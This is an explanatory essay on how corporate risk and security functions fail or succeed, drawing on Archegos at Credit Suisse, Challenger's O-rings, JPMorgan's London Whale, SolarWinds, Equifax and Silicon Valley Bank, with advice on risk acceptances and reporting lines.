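The last row uses a milder scenario because the business had asked for one, arguing that the shares were easy to sell and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The credit risk team agreed and used the milder scenario to judge Archegos until February 2021.

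Credit risk staff then began to make the business's case themselves. That autumn they supported a temporary increase in the amount that one of the bank's UK companies could risk under another scenario, warning that a sudden rise in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". According to the *Final Notice* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK bank regulator, the new limit was $900 million, only $100 million below the same company's limit for top-rated clearing houses and important governments. Credit risk staff in the UK had noted drawbacks to the proposal but didn't pass them on to the senior risk managers, who approved it the day they received it. In a January 2021 review, credit risk staff lowered Archegos's credit rating but recommended raising its potential exposure limit to $50 million, although the bank's guidance set a maximum of $10 million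 for a client with the new rating.

In February, credit risk suggested demanding another $1 billion of margin. The business unit replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million, most of which Archegos already had on deposit there. Meanwhile, the head of the risk unit inside the business learned that applying the existing margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share trading to its swaps would require another $3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he told credit risk. On March 8, a committee of senior executives decided to request $250 million if talks about better terms made no progress. Nobody who attended could later remember where that figure came from, and the bank never collected it.

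Between March 11 and 19, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of its gains, with approval from both groups of risk staff. The contract required these payments, but it also let the bank demand more initial margin at three days' notice. Archegos defaulted on March 26.

Credit Suisse's report blamed the business first, but found that the risk function had "adopted the business's justifications" for breaking the limits. The credit risk analyst who covered Archegos and his immediate supervisor did object. In September 2020 the analyst complained that a salesperson who was still learning the job was running the risk unit inside the business. That person had previously been Archegos's sales contact. More senior risk staff didn't support the analyst with any urgency.

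Deference wasn't the only cause. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021. Many staff had also stopped trusting the potential exposure figures after the bank changed the model in January 2020, which made it easier to dismiss the breaches. *How Credit Suisse rolled the dice on risk management — and lost* (Morris, Kinder and colleagues, 2021) reported that executives had pushed risk and compliance staff to be "more commercial". Its sources were unnamed current and former staff, and the bank declined to comment. No one can say how much of the loss a less friendly risk department would have prevented.

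The analyst also lacked the right allies. Internal audit had reported in October 2020 that the bank was slow to fix broken limits, partly because it set no deadlines. The audit found that 180 breaches caused by new trading or changes in collateral had been open for 47 days on average. This independently supported the analyst's complaint, but Archegos stayed over its limits for five more months. The heads of the business that served Archegos weren't invited to the committee's first discussion of Archegos. The group's CRO couldn't recall hearing of Archegos before March 24, two days before the default.

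Going along with the business didn't protect the risk staff either, as the bank dismissed people from both groups. Bloomberg reported that the bank punished 23 people in all, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay.

### Why keeping a distance also fails

Keeping risk staff away from the people they check can make them irrelevant, as once happened to Saxon's risk department. In interviews and surveys at 15 large banks in 2006 and 2007, Mikes found several chief risk officers (CROs) who worried about relying too heavily on regulators for their authority. Some said that large compliance projects created a bureaucracy that got in the way of managing risk. The eight CROs most involved in strategy had access to the chief executive or the board, and some of them often went around the bank looking for risks that the models missed. Mikes warned that a risk function could lose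 its credibility as an adviser if it leaned on regulation, and that too much advising could weaken its ability to police. She didn't test which did more damage.

Archegos is evidence that a control function can be both too far from the business and too close to it. Credit risk's computer system showed a client's total holdings but not its individual positions, so credit risk staff had to ask the risk unit inside the business to run any new test. They also worried about losing the client. "Closeness" therefore covers both access to information and sympathy with the business line's goals, and a control function needs much more access than sympathy.

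### Working closely without giving way

The simplest safeguard is to keep commercial reasons out of the risk assessment. At Credit Suisse, credit risk staff could have stated how much the bank stood to lose and left the business to explain what the client was worth. A more senior executive would then have heard a separate argument from each, instead of hearing the business's concern for the client's feelings from risk staff too.

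The function should be slow to change its tests at the business line's request. If there is a good reason to adopt a milder test, it can report both results for six months. Had Credit Suisse done this, its executives would have kept seeing the severe-crash figure next to the milder test's result.

Deadlines help because they make it harder to do nothing. After the default, the bank set strict deadlines for bringing exposures back under their limits. A software company could do the same with security fixes, for example by blocking a team's next release if the last fix it promised is a month overdue. The reviewer then doesn't have to choose each time between staying on good terms with the team and confronting it.

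A team of three or more can have one reviewer work with the programmers during design and another, who hasn't grown close to them, decide whether the product can ship. The second reviewer needs time to learn the product, perhaps a day or two for a large launch, so this is worth doing only for the riskiest launches. Swapping the roles every year keeps either reviewer from becoming permanently attached to one product team.

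Once a year, the function can also check which side has been giving way by counting how often the business line reduced a risk after an objection, and how often the function relaxed a limit, accepted a weaker test or extended a deadline. Some relaxations will be justified, because limits are sometimes set too low. But a one-sided count should worry the head of any control function, even if it gets along well with the business line. At Credit Suisse, for example, the credit risk function raised one of Archegos's limits from $20 million to $50 million and the other from $250 million to $500 million, while the portfolio kept growing.

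## Putting risks and decisions in writing

If Credit Suisse's executives had written down their reasons for seeking $250 million from Archegos, they could have explained the figure later, and somebody might have questioned it at the time.

A control function may put something in writing to inform whoever is making a decision, to make a named person responsible for the decision, or to leave evidence for an auditor, investigator or court. A document that suits one purpose can be bad for another. For example, an executive with ten minutes needs one page and a recommendation, but a reviewer who fears later blame tends to write six pages listing every earlier warning. The executive will probably take that as an accusation and stop reading.

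### How a risk acceptance works

A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named manager to proceed despite a known risk. Suppose the service that doesn't check who is calling it is used to pay customer refunds, and the product team wants to launch on Thursday. The security reviewer could fill in a form like this invented example.

| Entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | The service pays refunds to anyone on the company's network who asks. An intruder could send money to their own accounts. |
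| Likelihood | 2% in the 90 days after launch; could be as high as 5% |
| Loss | $4 million, including customers' losses |
| Evidence | The reviewer sent a false request in a test and the service paid it. Intruders have got into the network twice in five years. |
| Safer option | Delay the launch by two weeks to add the check, at a cost of $150,000 |
| Accepting manager | The head of payments, by name, with signature and date |
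| Expiry | 90 days after launch. The release system then blocks other changes to the service until the team adds the check. |
| Trigger for earlier review | Any break-in to the network, or a second product starting to use the service |

Two break-ins in five years suggest about a 10% chance of one in any 90 days, and the reviewer guesses that one intruder in five would find the service. Together these give a 2% chance of losing $4 million, an expected loss of $80,000. This is less than the cost of waiting, so the head of payments can reasonably launch. But if the true chance is 5%, the expected loss is $200,000 and waiting would be cheaper. The reviewer and the head of payments can now argue about that probability, which is more productive than arguing about whether the security team is too cautious.

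The expiry date matters because the calculation changes after the launch. If the flaw stays open for a year, the chance of a theft rises to about 8% and the expected loss to about $310,000. The fix no longer delays anything and costs perhaps $20,000 of programmers' time. Accepting the risk therefore made sense at launch but no longer does three months later. Ninety days without a theft, which somebody will probably cite as a reason to renew, are weak evidence of safety because they are 90% likely even if the true chance is five times the reviewer's estimate.

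The manager who accepts the risk needs the power to delay the launch and should be accountable for any loss. If a product manager whose bonus depends on Thursday's launch can sign alone, the form will change very little. Someone senior should also add up the expected losses across all the forms. Fifty acceptances like this one carry an expected loss of $4 million every 90 days, which nobody would notice from reading them one at a time.

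### Boisjoly's memo

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, with the second intended as a backup in case the first failed.

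Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the boosters from a flight a year earlier and found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol calculated that the rings had been at 53°F, colder than on any other flight. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recalls that tests that March made the cold look more dangerous. A ring at 50°F lost contact with the metal for more than ten minutes, whereas the leaks happened within 0.6 seconds of ignition. Thiokol's engineering managers thought the result was too sensitive to release, and NASA first saw it in July.

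By then Thiokol had found worse damage from an April flight. At the rocket's nozzle, which used a different type of joint, the first ring had never sealed and gas had eroded the second. On July 31, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if this happened in a joint between the booster's segments, the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order--loss of human life". He asked for an official full-time team to solve the problem. His boss co-signed the memo but stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to investigators after the accident.

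The memo got Boisjoly roughly what he asked for. The team held its first official meeting on August 15, and Lund announced the team five days later. But Boisjoly hadn't asked anyone to stop the flights, and he didn't mention the cold in the memo.

The team then struggled to get anything done. On October 1 Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report with the word "HELP!", which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident quoted. Three days later Boisjoly complained in his own report that a purchase request passed through six to eight people before anyone ordered the item. The team had asked for its own specialists and technicians, but Joe Kilminster, a vice president, had decided it didn't need them. Boisjoly got no reply to his report and never found out whether its contents went any higher.

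### How recorded damage became acceptable

NASA had its own version of a risk acceptance. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on the shuttle because of the April damage. NASA staff then had to resolve the problem, or explain why it wouldn't recur, before each flight. Mulloy himself waived the constraint for six flights in a row, as if the product manager in the refund example had written the form, signed it and renewed it six times. NASA's rules required him to report the constraint to the next level of management, but the Commission found that the managers there apparently didn't know it existed.

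Five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall marked the O-ring problem as closed in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Thiokol had requested the closure. The Commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, why he wanted to close a problem he was still working on, and he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had refused the request and that the closure was an error. But because the problem was listed as closed, no one raised the constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

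Warnings also lost detail as they moved up to senior managers. In February 1985 Mulloy took an 18-page analysis of the cold January flight to a review at Marshall, with a statement that low temperature had made a leak more likely. For the top-level review that month, someone reduced it to a single chart that left out temperature and listed the problem as an "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy". Boisjoly says NASA's managers had insisted on softening his point about the cold.

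The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the larger pattern the "normalization of deviance". In *System Effects*, she argues that each decision to keep launching made sense to managers and engineers at the time. A flight with a damaged ring was often followed by one with little or no damage, which persuaded them that they had understood the problem. When damage recurred, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each review relied on the conclusions of the one before. As Vaughan put it in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

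The measurements fit Vaughan's account. The designers had expected no erosion of the rings. By March 1984, NASA was accepting a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches because a test ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches cut away, a margin of about 5%. On the April 1985 flight, a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches. Managers plausibly blamed the prelaunch leak test and changed it. But when they presented the damage at the next top-level review, they didn't mention that it was more than twice the maximum under their latest model.

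The Commission put more of the blame on managers at Marshall, who it thought tended to keep serious problems to themselves. Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew about the erosion and that senior officials misjudged it because they depended on the project's own engineers for information. At a briefing in August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a list of every case of damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying, which supports her account. The Commission's explanation better fits the night before the launch, when managers at Marshall knew of a specific objection and didn't pass it on.

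If Vaughan is right, more paperwork can make the problem worse, because each signed acceptance becomes the standard for the next. A company can partly guard against this by listing the original limit and every later relaxation at the top of the form. A NASA manager would then have seen "designed for zero, accepted 0.090, found 0.171", which is much harder to approve than "similar to previous flights".

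### The signed fax

On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of 26°F to 29°F at launch the next morning. That evening Thiokol's engineers faxed 13 charts to NASA and recommended by telephone against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Kilminster supported them. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

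Mulloy argued that the evidence was inconclusive, and Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, which became half an hour. Boisjoly, in *Telecon Meeting*, describes putting photographs of the blackened joints in front of the managers, who wouldn't discuss them. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted without the engineers who had argued against launching, and Thiokol changed its recommendation.

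Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the boosters were ready. That evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't. Lund testified that he noticed the switch only days later. A written rule about who had to prove what might have helped him notice it sooner.

Hardy asked for the new recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed it and faxed it over. His signature made clear who was responsible, but the fax was dangerously incomplete. Kilminster acknowledged that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seal, yet he left out the 53°F limit and the fact that engineers still objected.

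William Lucas, Marshall's director, saw the fax at about 5 a.m., just after hearing that some people at Thiokol had first recommended waiting. When the Commission asked why he hadn't told more senior officials, Lucas pointed to the document Kilminster had signed and said the signature had reassured him that the argument was over.

The officials who ran the shuttle program and the launch never heard about the objection. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he decided not to tell them. The Commission concluded that they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. After an accident, officials have an obvious reason to say they would have postponed. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol is better evidence that the objection could have delayed the launch, because he announced it before the accident.

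A decision record should therefore include the strongest objection, in the objector's own words, and say whether the objector still holds it. When Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with Thiokol's final recommendation, nobody spoke. Staying silent on a conference call, with four of one's managers in the room, is much easier than signing a false statement of agreement.

### Did the engineers present their evidence badly?

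Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, thinks better charts would have stopped the Challenger launch. In *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, he points out that the engineers gave temperatures for only two of the 24 earlier shuttle flights. Gas had leaked past an O-ring on both, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F. To a skeptical manager, this looked like evidence that temperature made no difference. The engineers had also left their names off the title page.

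In the full flight history, the Commission found that all four flights with rings at 63°F or below had damage from heat or gas, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be only about one in 300. Tufte plotted damage against temperature for every flight and extended the scale down to the temperature forecast for Challenger, making it obvious how far the launch went beyond anything NASA had tried.

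Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn this chart. In September 1985, Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures and other data, and received none of it. They also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong things, because he mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures and scored general damage, when the engineers' main fear was that cold rings wouldn't seal at all. The color of the grease showed that the leak at 53°F was much larger than the one at 75°F. The engineers were recommending that NASA not fly so far outside its experience, and that recommendation didn't depend on proving a trend.

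Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the reply is convincing about blame. Tufte is still right that the charts were unlikely to persuade anyone who wasn't already worried. With the data they had, the engineers could have opened by saying that they had asked for the temperatures four months earlier, still didn't have them, and so couldn't show that a launch below 53°F was safe. NASA's managers would then have had to explain why they wanted to launch without the data. Boisjoly did mention on the call that he had been trying to get more data since October, and he remembers Mason giving him a scolding look for it.

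Even a better chart might well have failed to stop the launch. Thiokol's managers had accepted the engineers' conclusion before NASA objected, and the Commission found that they changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. Better charts would have made that reversal more embarrassing without making NASA a less important customer.

### JPMorgan's 330 broken limits

Unlike Boisjoly, who had incomplete evidence, JPMorgan Chase had plenty of evidence about the 2012 "London Whale" trades, which were named after a trader's enormous positions and lost the bank $6.2 billion. The main public investigation is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), the subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, said investigators had found a trading operation that "ignored limits on risk-taking, hid losses, dodged oversight".

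Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* reports that investigators found the London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012. This is about four times per trading day, although many of these were probably repeat counts of limits that stayed broken. One limit had been broken for 71 days by April 17, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. An automatic email that day put the excess at 1,074%, which would mean the risk was almost 12 times the limit.

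The bank's staff and its regulator received these warnings but did little to reduce the risk.

| Who | What they knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A key risk manager | In February, one risk measure projected a loss of $6.3 billion | Called the projection "garbage" |
| Senior executives, up to chief executive Jamie Dimon | The bank wanted to change how it measured risk | Approved the change |
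| The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's regulator | The bank's own reports showed hundreds of broken limits | Concentrated on parts of the bank it thought riskier |

*Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, from the American Bankruptcy Institute, reports the projected loss of $6.3 billion, which was very close to the final loss. The other details come from Mother Jones. A single accurate forecast doesn't prove that the measure was reliable, and the risk manager may have had reasons to distrust it. But when someone dismisses a projected loss that large, another person should have to check the reasons. The new risk measure that executives preferred was flawed, and the bank withdrew it in May, after the losses had become a scandal.

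JPMorgan's system was good at creating evidence and quite good at spreading information, but very bad at making anyone take responsibility for the risk, because trading continued whether or not someone answered the emails. The bank could have started a risk acceptance process for each breach, requiring a named executive, by the next evening, to either cut the position or sign to accept the excess until a fixed date. An executive facing four of these decisions a day would soon have had to reduce the trades or openly ask for higher limits.

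Hundreds of breaches can also mean that the limits are badly set, in which case staff learn to ignore them. The company should then change the limits through a separate decision, with reasons. If it leaves them in place while staff keep breaching them, nobody can tell which breaches are dangerous.

### When the author becomes a defendant

The London Whale emails helped investigators because the bank had kept them. A company's lawyers may discourage staff from writing down risks at all, because a plaintiff who finds a signed risk acceptance can show that the company knew about a flaw and decided not to fix it.

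This danger became personal for information-security staff in October 2023, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer (CISO), Timothy Brown. Russian hackers had carried out a huge attack on the company, and the SEC accused it and Brown of misleading investors about its security. The law firm Alston & Bird says the suit was the SEC's first formal action against a CISO. The SEC also argued that the company's weak security was a failure of its internal accounting controls, a theory that could have applied to almost any listed company with poor security.

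In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the accounting claim, but let a narrow fraud claim go ahead against SolarWinds and Brown over the "Security Statement", a description of the company's security practices on its website. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* argues that the SEC would have struggled to win at trial. Brown hadn't drafted the statement, and the company had published it for customers almost a year before it sold shares to the public.

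The two sides told the court in July 2025 they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the case against both defendants. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond "the exercise of its discretion". The SEC can't bring the same claims again. But no court decided whether Brown had deceived anyone, and the SEC could still sue another CISO over a similar statement.

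American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders had feared the case would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage CISOs from documenting flaws. The fear is reasonable, because a frank internal document is often the best evidence that someone knew a public statement was false. But the fear isn't evidence that CISOs documented fewer flaws, which would be very hard to measure.

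The surviving claim was about what the company had told outsiders. A CISO who records a serious flaw should therefore check whether it contradicts what the company promises customers and, if so, ask whoever is responsible to correct the promise. Leaving the flaw out of the records would leave the promise false and make it less likely that anyone fixes the flaw.

Lawyers can still improve how staff write. They can encourage reviewers to write "the service paid a false refund request in a test on March 3" instead of "this is criminally negligent", which is a legal opinion from someone who isn't a lawyer and will look terrible in court. Each record also needs a later entry saying what the company did about the problem. Otherwise, a flaw the team fixed in a week will look as if it stayed open for years. Restricting who can read a document is more dangerous. Marking Boisjoly's memo "COMPANY PRIVATE"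 may have protected Thiokol for a few months, but it also kept the memo from people at NASA who could have acted on it.

### When writing changes a decision

Thiokol's first recommendation came closest to preventing the Challenger disaster. Hardy wouldn't launch without the contractor's agreement, so NASA would have had to wait as long as Thiokol stood by the recommendation. Boisjoly's July memo worked on a smaller scale because he made a specific request to a vice president who could grant it. His October report and JPMorgan's emails were also accurate, but work carried on as usual if the recipients did nothing, and these documents mainly helped investigators assign blame.

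Timing also matters, though an early warning isn't always easier to act on. Boisjoly says the engineers had less than an hour to prepare their charts for the January 27 call, while NASA headquarters had the history of damage in August, five months before the accident. The August briefing was probably the best opportunity to stop, since no countdown was under way. But NASA's managers expected a redesign to take about two years, and waiting for it would have meant grounding the shuttle, while the engineers on the January call were asking only to wait for warmer weather.

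If the head of payments refuses to sign the refund form, the reviewer should first ask which entry is wrong and correct it if the objection is fair. If they just don't want their name on it, the reviewer can send the form to their boss, with the launch date and a request for a decision by Wednesday. A company that takes risk acceptance seriously will have a rule that the launch waits until somebody signs. Without such a rule, the product may ship on Thursday anyway. The reviewer should then file a short, factual note of who received the warning and when, but shouldn't expect it to protect customers unless someone who can fix the service reads it.

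## Choosing a reporting line and protecting independence

A reviewer who sends the unsigned refund form to a more senior manager is escalating, which means taking an unresolved disagreement to a higher level of the company. Escalating helps only if that manager can say no without much harm to their own interests. If the reviewer's boss also runs the payments business, the form goes to someone who wants Thursday's launch as much as the head of payments does, and who will set the reviewer's bonus in December.

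### Five possible lines

The head of a control function usually reports to an operating executive, the chief legal officer, the chief executive, a board committee, or two of these.

| Boss | Who sets pay and can dismiss | What the function tends to hear | How a dispute moves up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating head, such as the chief information officer (CIO) | An executive whose own targets the function may threaten | Plans and problems, early | Slowly, because the boss is often on the other side |
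| Chief legal officer | An executive with no product to ship | Lawsuits, contracts and regulators' letters, but engineering plans late | One step to the chief executive, through someone who may not follow the technical argument |
| Chief executive | The person most responsible for growth | Strategy and the largest launches | At once, but it stops there if the chief executive wants the launch |
| Board committee | Directors | Whatever executives send, unless the function has its own access to staff and data | Directly, but the committee may meet only a few times a year |
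| Two bosses | Depends on how the company splits the powers | Potentially the most | Quickly, if the function can go to the board without asking the executive first |

An operating head can tell the security team about a project on the day it starts and order engineers to fix a flaw the same afternoon. A board committee can't do either, though it has no launch of its own to protect. If the team finds a flaw the day after a quarterly meeting, the flaw could wait three months for the next meeting unless the team's head can call the committee's chair.

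Having two bosses can combine these advantages, but the result depends on which boss holds which power. Suppose a company's security chief, the CISO, takes daily direction from the CIO, while the board's audit committee appoints the CISO, sets the pay and has to agree to any dismissal. The CIO can still give the CISO work but can't easily punish a refusal. If the CIO instead sets the pay and the committee only receives a quarterly presentation, the second reporting line adds little beyond that meeting, although the organisation chart looks the same in both cases.

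### Whom risk chiefs answered to in the financial crisis

The Risk Management Index leaves out whom a bank's CRO reports to. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected that information for 2006 and compared it with how the banks' shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008.

The study covers 372 US banks, but only 85 of them, mostly large ones, disclosed enough for the comparison of reporting lines. Seven of the 85 had a CRO who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The other 72, which served as the baseline, had no CRO or one who reported to someone else. The estimates below control for differences in size, capital, earlier returns and several features of the board.

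| CRO reports to | Share return over the 18 months | Profit in 2007 and 2008, as a share of 2006 equity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board (7 banks) | 24 percentage points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| The chief executive (6 banks) | 28 percentage points lower | 17 points lower |

The 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their share value. On these estimates, a bank that would otherwise have lost 26% would have lost about 2% if its CRO reported to the board and 54% if its CRO reported to the chief executive.

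Differences this large are suspect because they come from only 13 banks. If one of the six banks in the second group did 60 points worse for a reason unrelated to risk management, the group's average would fall by ten points. The study's statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 7 to 41 points for the advantage of reporting to the board, and of almost nothing to 55 points for the disadvantage of reporting to the chief executive.

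Among the same 85 banks, having a board risk committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, and each meeting a year with returns about 5 points higher. It is hard to believe that these were causal effects, because a committee would then have lowered returns unless it met more than six times a year, and the average was about four. It is much more likely that banks with committees differed from the rest in ways the study couldn't measure, and the same could be true of banks whose CRO reported to the board.

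Aebi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they had no valid instrument to solve it, but one of their checks helps a little. Banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again ten years later, which suggests that some banks persistently take more risk. If that fully explained the reporting-line results, they should have shrunk when the researchers controlled for each bank's performance in 1998, but they became slightly larger in this test, which used the 75 banks that already existed then.

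Giving the CRO a seat on the executive board made no detectable difference to returns. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some versions of the analysis they did worse. The researchers suspect that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. Reporting to the board gives a CRO a way around the chief executive, but it can't help much if the directors want the same risks as the chief executive.

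They conclude that the CRO and the chief executive should have equal rank and ideally both report to the board, but warn that this might reduce a bank's profits somewhat in ordinary years. The later study of banks that had to appoint a CRO under the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't settle the matter, because it tested whether a bank had a CRO, not whom the CRO reported to. The 2012 result is a reason to prefer reporting to the board when the other considerations are closely balanced, but it is too weak to justify much more.

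### Equifax separated security from the people who fixed software

At the credit-reporting company Equifax, the security chief reported to the chief legal officer, so security was formally independent of the information technology (IT) department whose systems it was supposed to protect. In 2017 attackers stole personal information about roughly 148 million people. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), its Republican staff investigated for 14 months and concluded that the breach was "entirely preventable".

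The attackers used a flaw in Struts, a software component that Equifax knew it should update. IT World Canada's *Congress report* quotes the staff's finding that Equifax left the critical flaw open for 145 days. Equifax also had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, which could have shown data leaving the company. The device needed a valid digital certificate to inspect the traffic, but its certificate had expired 19 months before anyone discovered the breach.

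According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Lessons From the House Report on the Equifax Breach*, the staff blamed the management structure for part of this. Responsibilities were blurred between the CIO, the security chief and the CIO's subordinates, which left a gap between writing IT policy and carrying it out. A security team in this position can require staff to install urgent updates within days, but the people who install them report to a different executive, and neither executive is clearly responsible for checking that they do.

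The structure apparently came from a personality conflict rather than a theory of independence. According to an author at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, the security chief and the CIO had clashed about ten years earlier, when the security chief reported to the CIO. The author thinks the separation was the ultimate reason for the breach, because the two departments rarely communicated.

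Equifax's former chief executive, Richard Smith, instead told Congress that the breach happened largely because one employee hadn't forwarded an email about the flaw. House staff identified the employee as Graeme Payne, a senior vice president and CIO for some of the company's systems, who called the testimony a "gross simplification" (Carrier Management, 2018). Payne has an obvious interest in saying so, but if one unforwarded email could leave a critical flaw open for 145 days, nobody was reliably checking whether the company had installed the update.

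Moving security under the CIO would probably have helped with that, since one executive could then have ordered the update and asked for proof, but it is much less clear that the move would have prevented the breach. An audit had found "a number of significant deficiencies" in how Equifax updated its software. A CIO who tolerated those deficiencies while security reported to the legal department could have kept tolerating them after becoming the security chief's boss, and could also have stopped the security chief from complaining to anyone else.

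The Equifax case is therefore better evidence of what a security team outside IT needs than of where a CISO should report. Such a team needs a list of every system with a named owner for each, and a way to check directly which software version each machine is running instead of relying on email replies. When an urgent update is overdue, the CIO and the CISO's boss should get the same notice on the same day.

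### Silicon Valley Bank's risk chief answered to the board on paper

Silicon Valley Bank had the reporting line that Aebi and colleagues would recommend. According to Fortune (2023), the bank stated in its filings that its chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board's Risk Committee, which was responsible for hiring, evaluating and dismissing the CRO.

But in a May 2022 letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's banking regulator told the bank's directors that, in practice, the committee hadn't held private sessions with the CRO. It also relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance, as the audit committee did for the head of internal audit. The bank's management-level risk committees only gave advice, while committees run by the business made most risk decisions. The examiners concluded that the risk function "either lacks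 or has not effectively used its authority and stature".

The bank failed the following March. It had taken in a large volume of deposits from technology companies when interest rates were low and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when rates rose. The order of events in 2022 helps show what the vacancy in the chief risk officer's post contributed.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
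| January 2022 | The bank discusses with supervisors a plan to assume that deposits will last longer |
| February | The chief executive indicates that the CRO will be replaced |
| March | The bank starts removing hedges that protect it against rising rates |
| April | The bank adopts the new assumption about deposits, and the CRO steps down on April 29 |
| July | The bank removes the remaining hedges and begins repeatedly failing its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals |
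| Late December | A new CRO starts |
| March 10, 2023 | The bank fails |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes most of these events. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports the CRO's departure date, citing the bank's filing.

#### The new assumption about deposits

The bank measured its long-term exposure to interest rates by estimating how much its "economic value of equity" would change if rates moved. Economic value of equity is today's value of what the bank would receive from its assets minus today's value of what it would have to pay out.

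Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of bonds that lose about 5% of their value, or $5 billion, when rates rise by one percentage point. It also has $90 billion of deposits on which it pays little or no interest. These deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, because borrowing the money elsewhere would cost more. The longer customers leave their money in the bank, the larger the benefit. If the bank assumes two years, the gain is about $1.8 billion and the net loss is $3.2 billion. If it assumes four years, the gain is $3.6 billion and the net loss is $1.4 billion. A bank that limits its net loss to $2 billion could end a breach without selling any bonds by changing this one assumption in its model.

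These figures are invented, but Silicon Valley Bank did essentially the same thing. It had broken its long-term limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, after a study by a consultant and its own staff, it lengthened the assumed life of its deposits, which lowered its reported risk. The Federal Reserve found the change poorly supported, partly because the deposits were too recent to show how long they would stay. Rates kept rising, customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest, and the bank was soon over its limits again.

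The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that by the end of 2022 the bank had unrealised losses of about $15.2 billion on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, compared with total equity of $15.5 billion. After the bank announced a loss on other bonds and a plan to raise capital, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next. The federal insurance fund's estimated loss was $16.1 billion.

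#### How much the vacancy mattered

The bank had no CRO for about eight months, but this probably mattered less than news coverage after the failure suggested. The bank was breaking its limits long before the vacancy, and it planned and adopted the new assumption while it still had a CRO. The bank removed its last hedges during the vacancy, but it had started removing them in March.

Both the bank and its supervisors had concluded that the CRO lacked the experience to do the job at a large bank, so the chief executive does not appear to have been getting rid of a troublesome critic. A committee of senior risk officers filled in, but in August many of its members were new and still completing their first assessments. A federal rule required the bank to have a suitably experienced CRO. Supervisors could have cited a violation but chose not to because the bank was looking for a replacement,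 so the rule had no practical effect for those eight months.

Banking Dive reports that the committee more than doubled its meetings, to 18. The committees that Aebi and colleagues studied averaged four. The committee had also received reports that the bank was over its long-term interest-rate limits. But the board had left this measure out of its formal statement of how much risk the bank would take, and the Federal Reserve's reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew about the breaches.

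The risk staff who were supposed to challenge the business on interest rates tended to collaborate with it instead. Executives had little financial reason to want stronger challenges, because their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measure of risk.

#### Thirty-one open findings

The bank had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve examiners when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Fed's *Executive Summary*. A dated list from the Fed shows that the oldest was from June 2019 and that 15 had been open for more than a year. Examiners had marked 12 of the 31 as requiring immediate attention.

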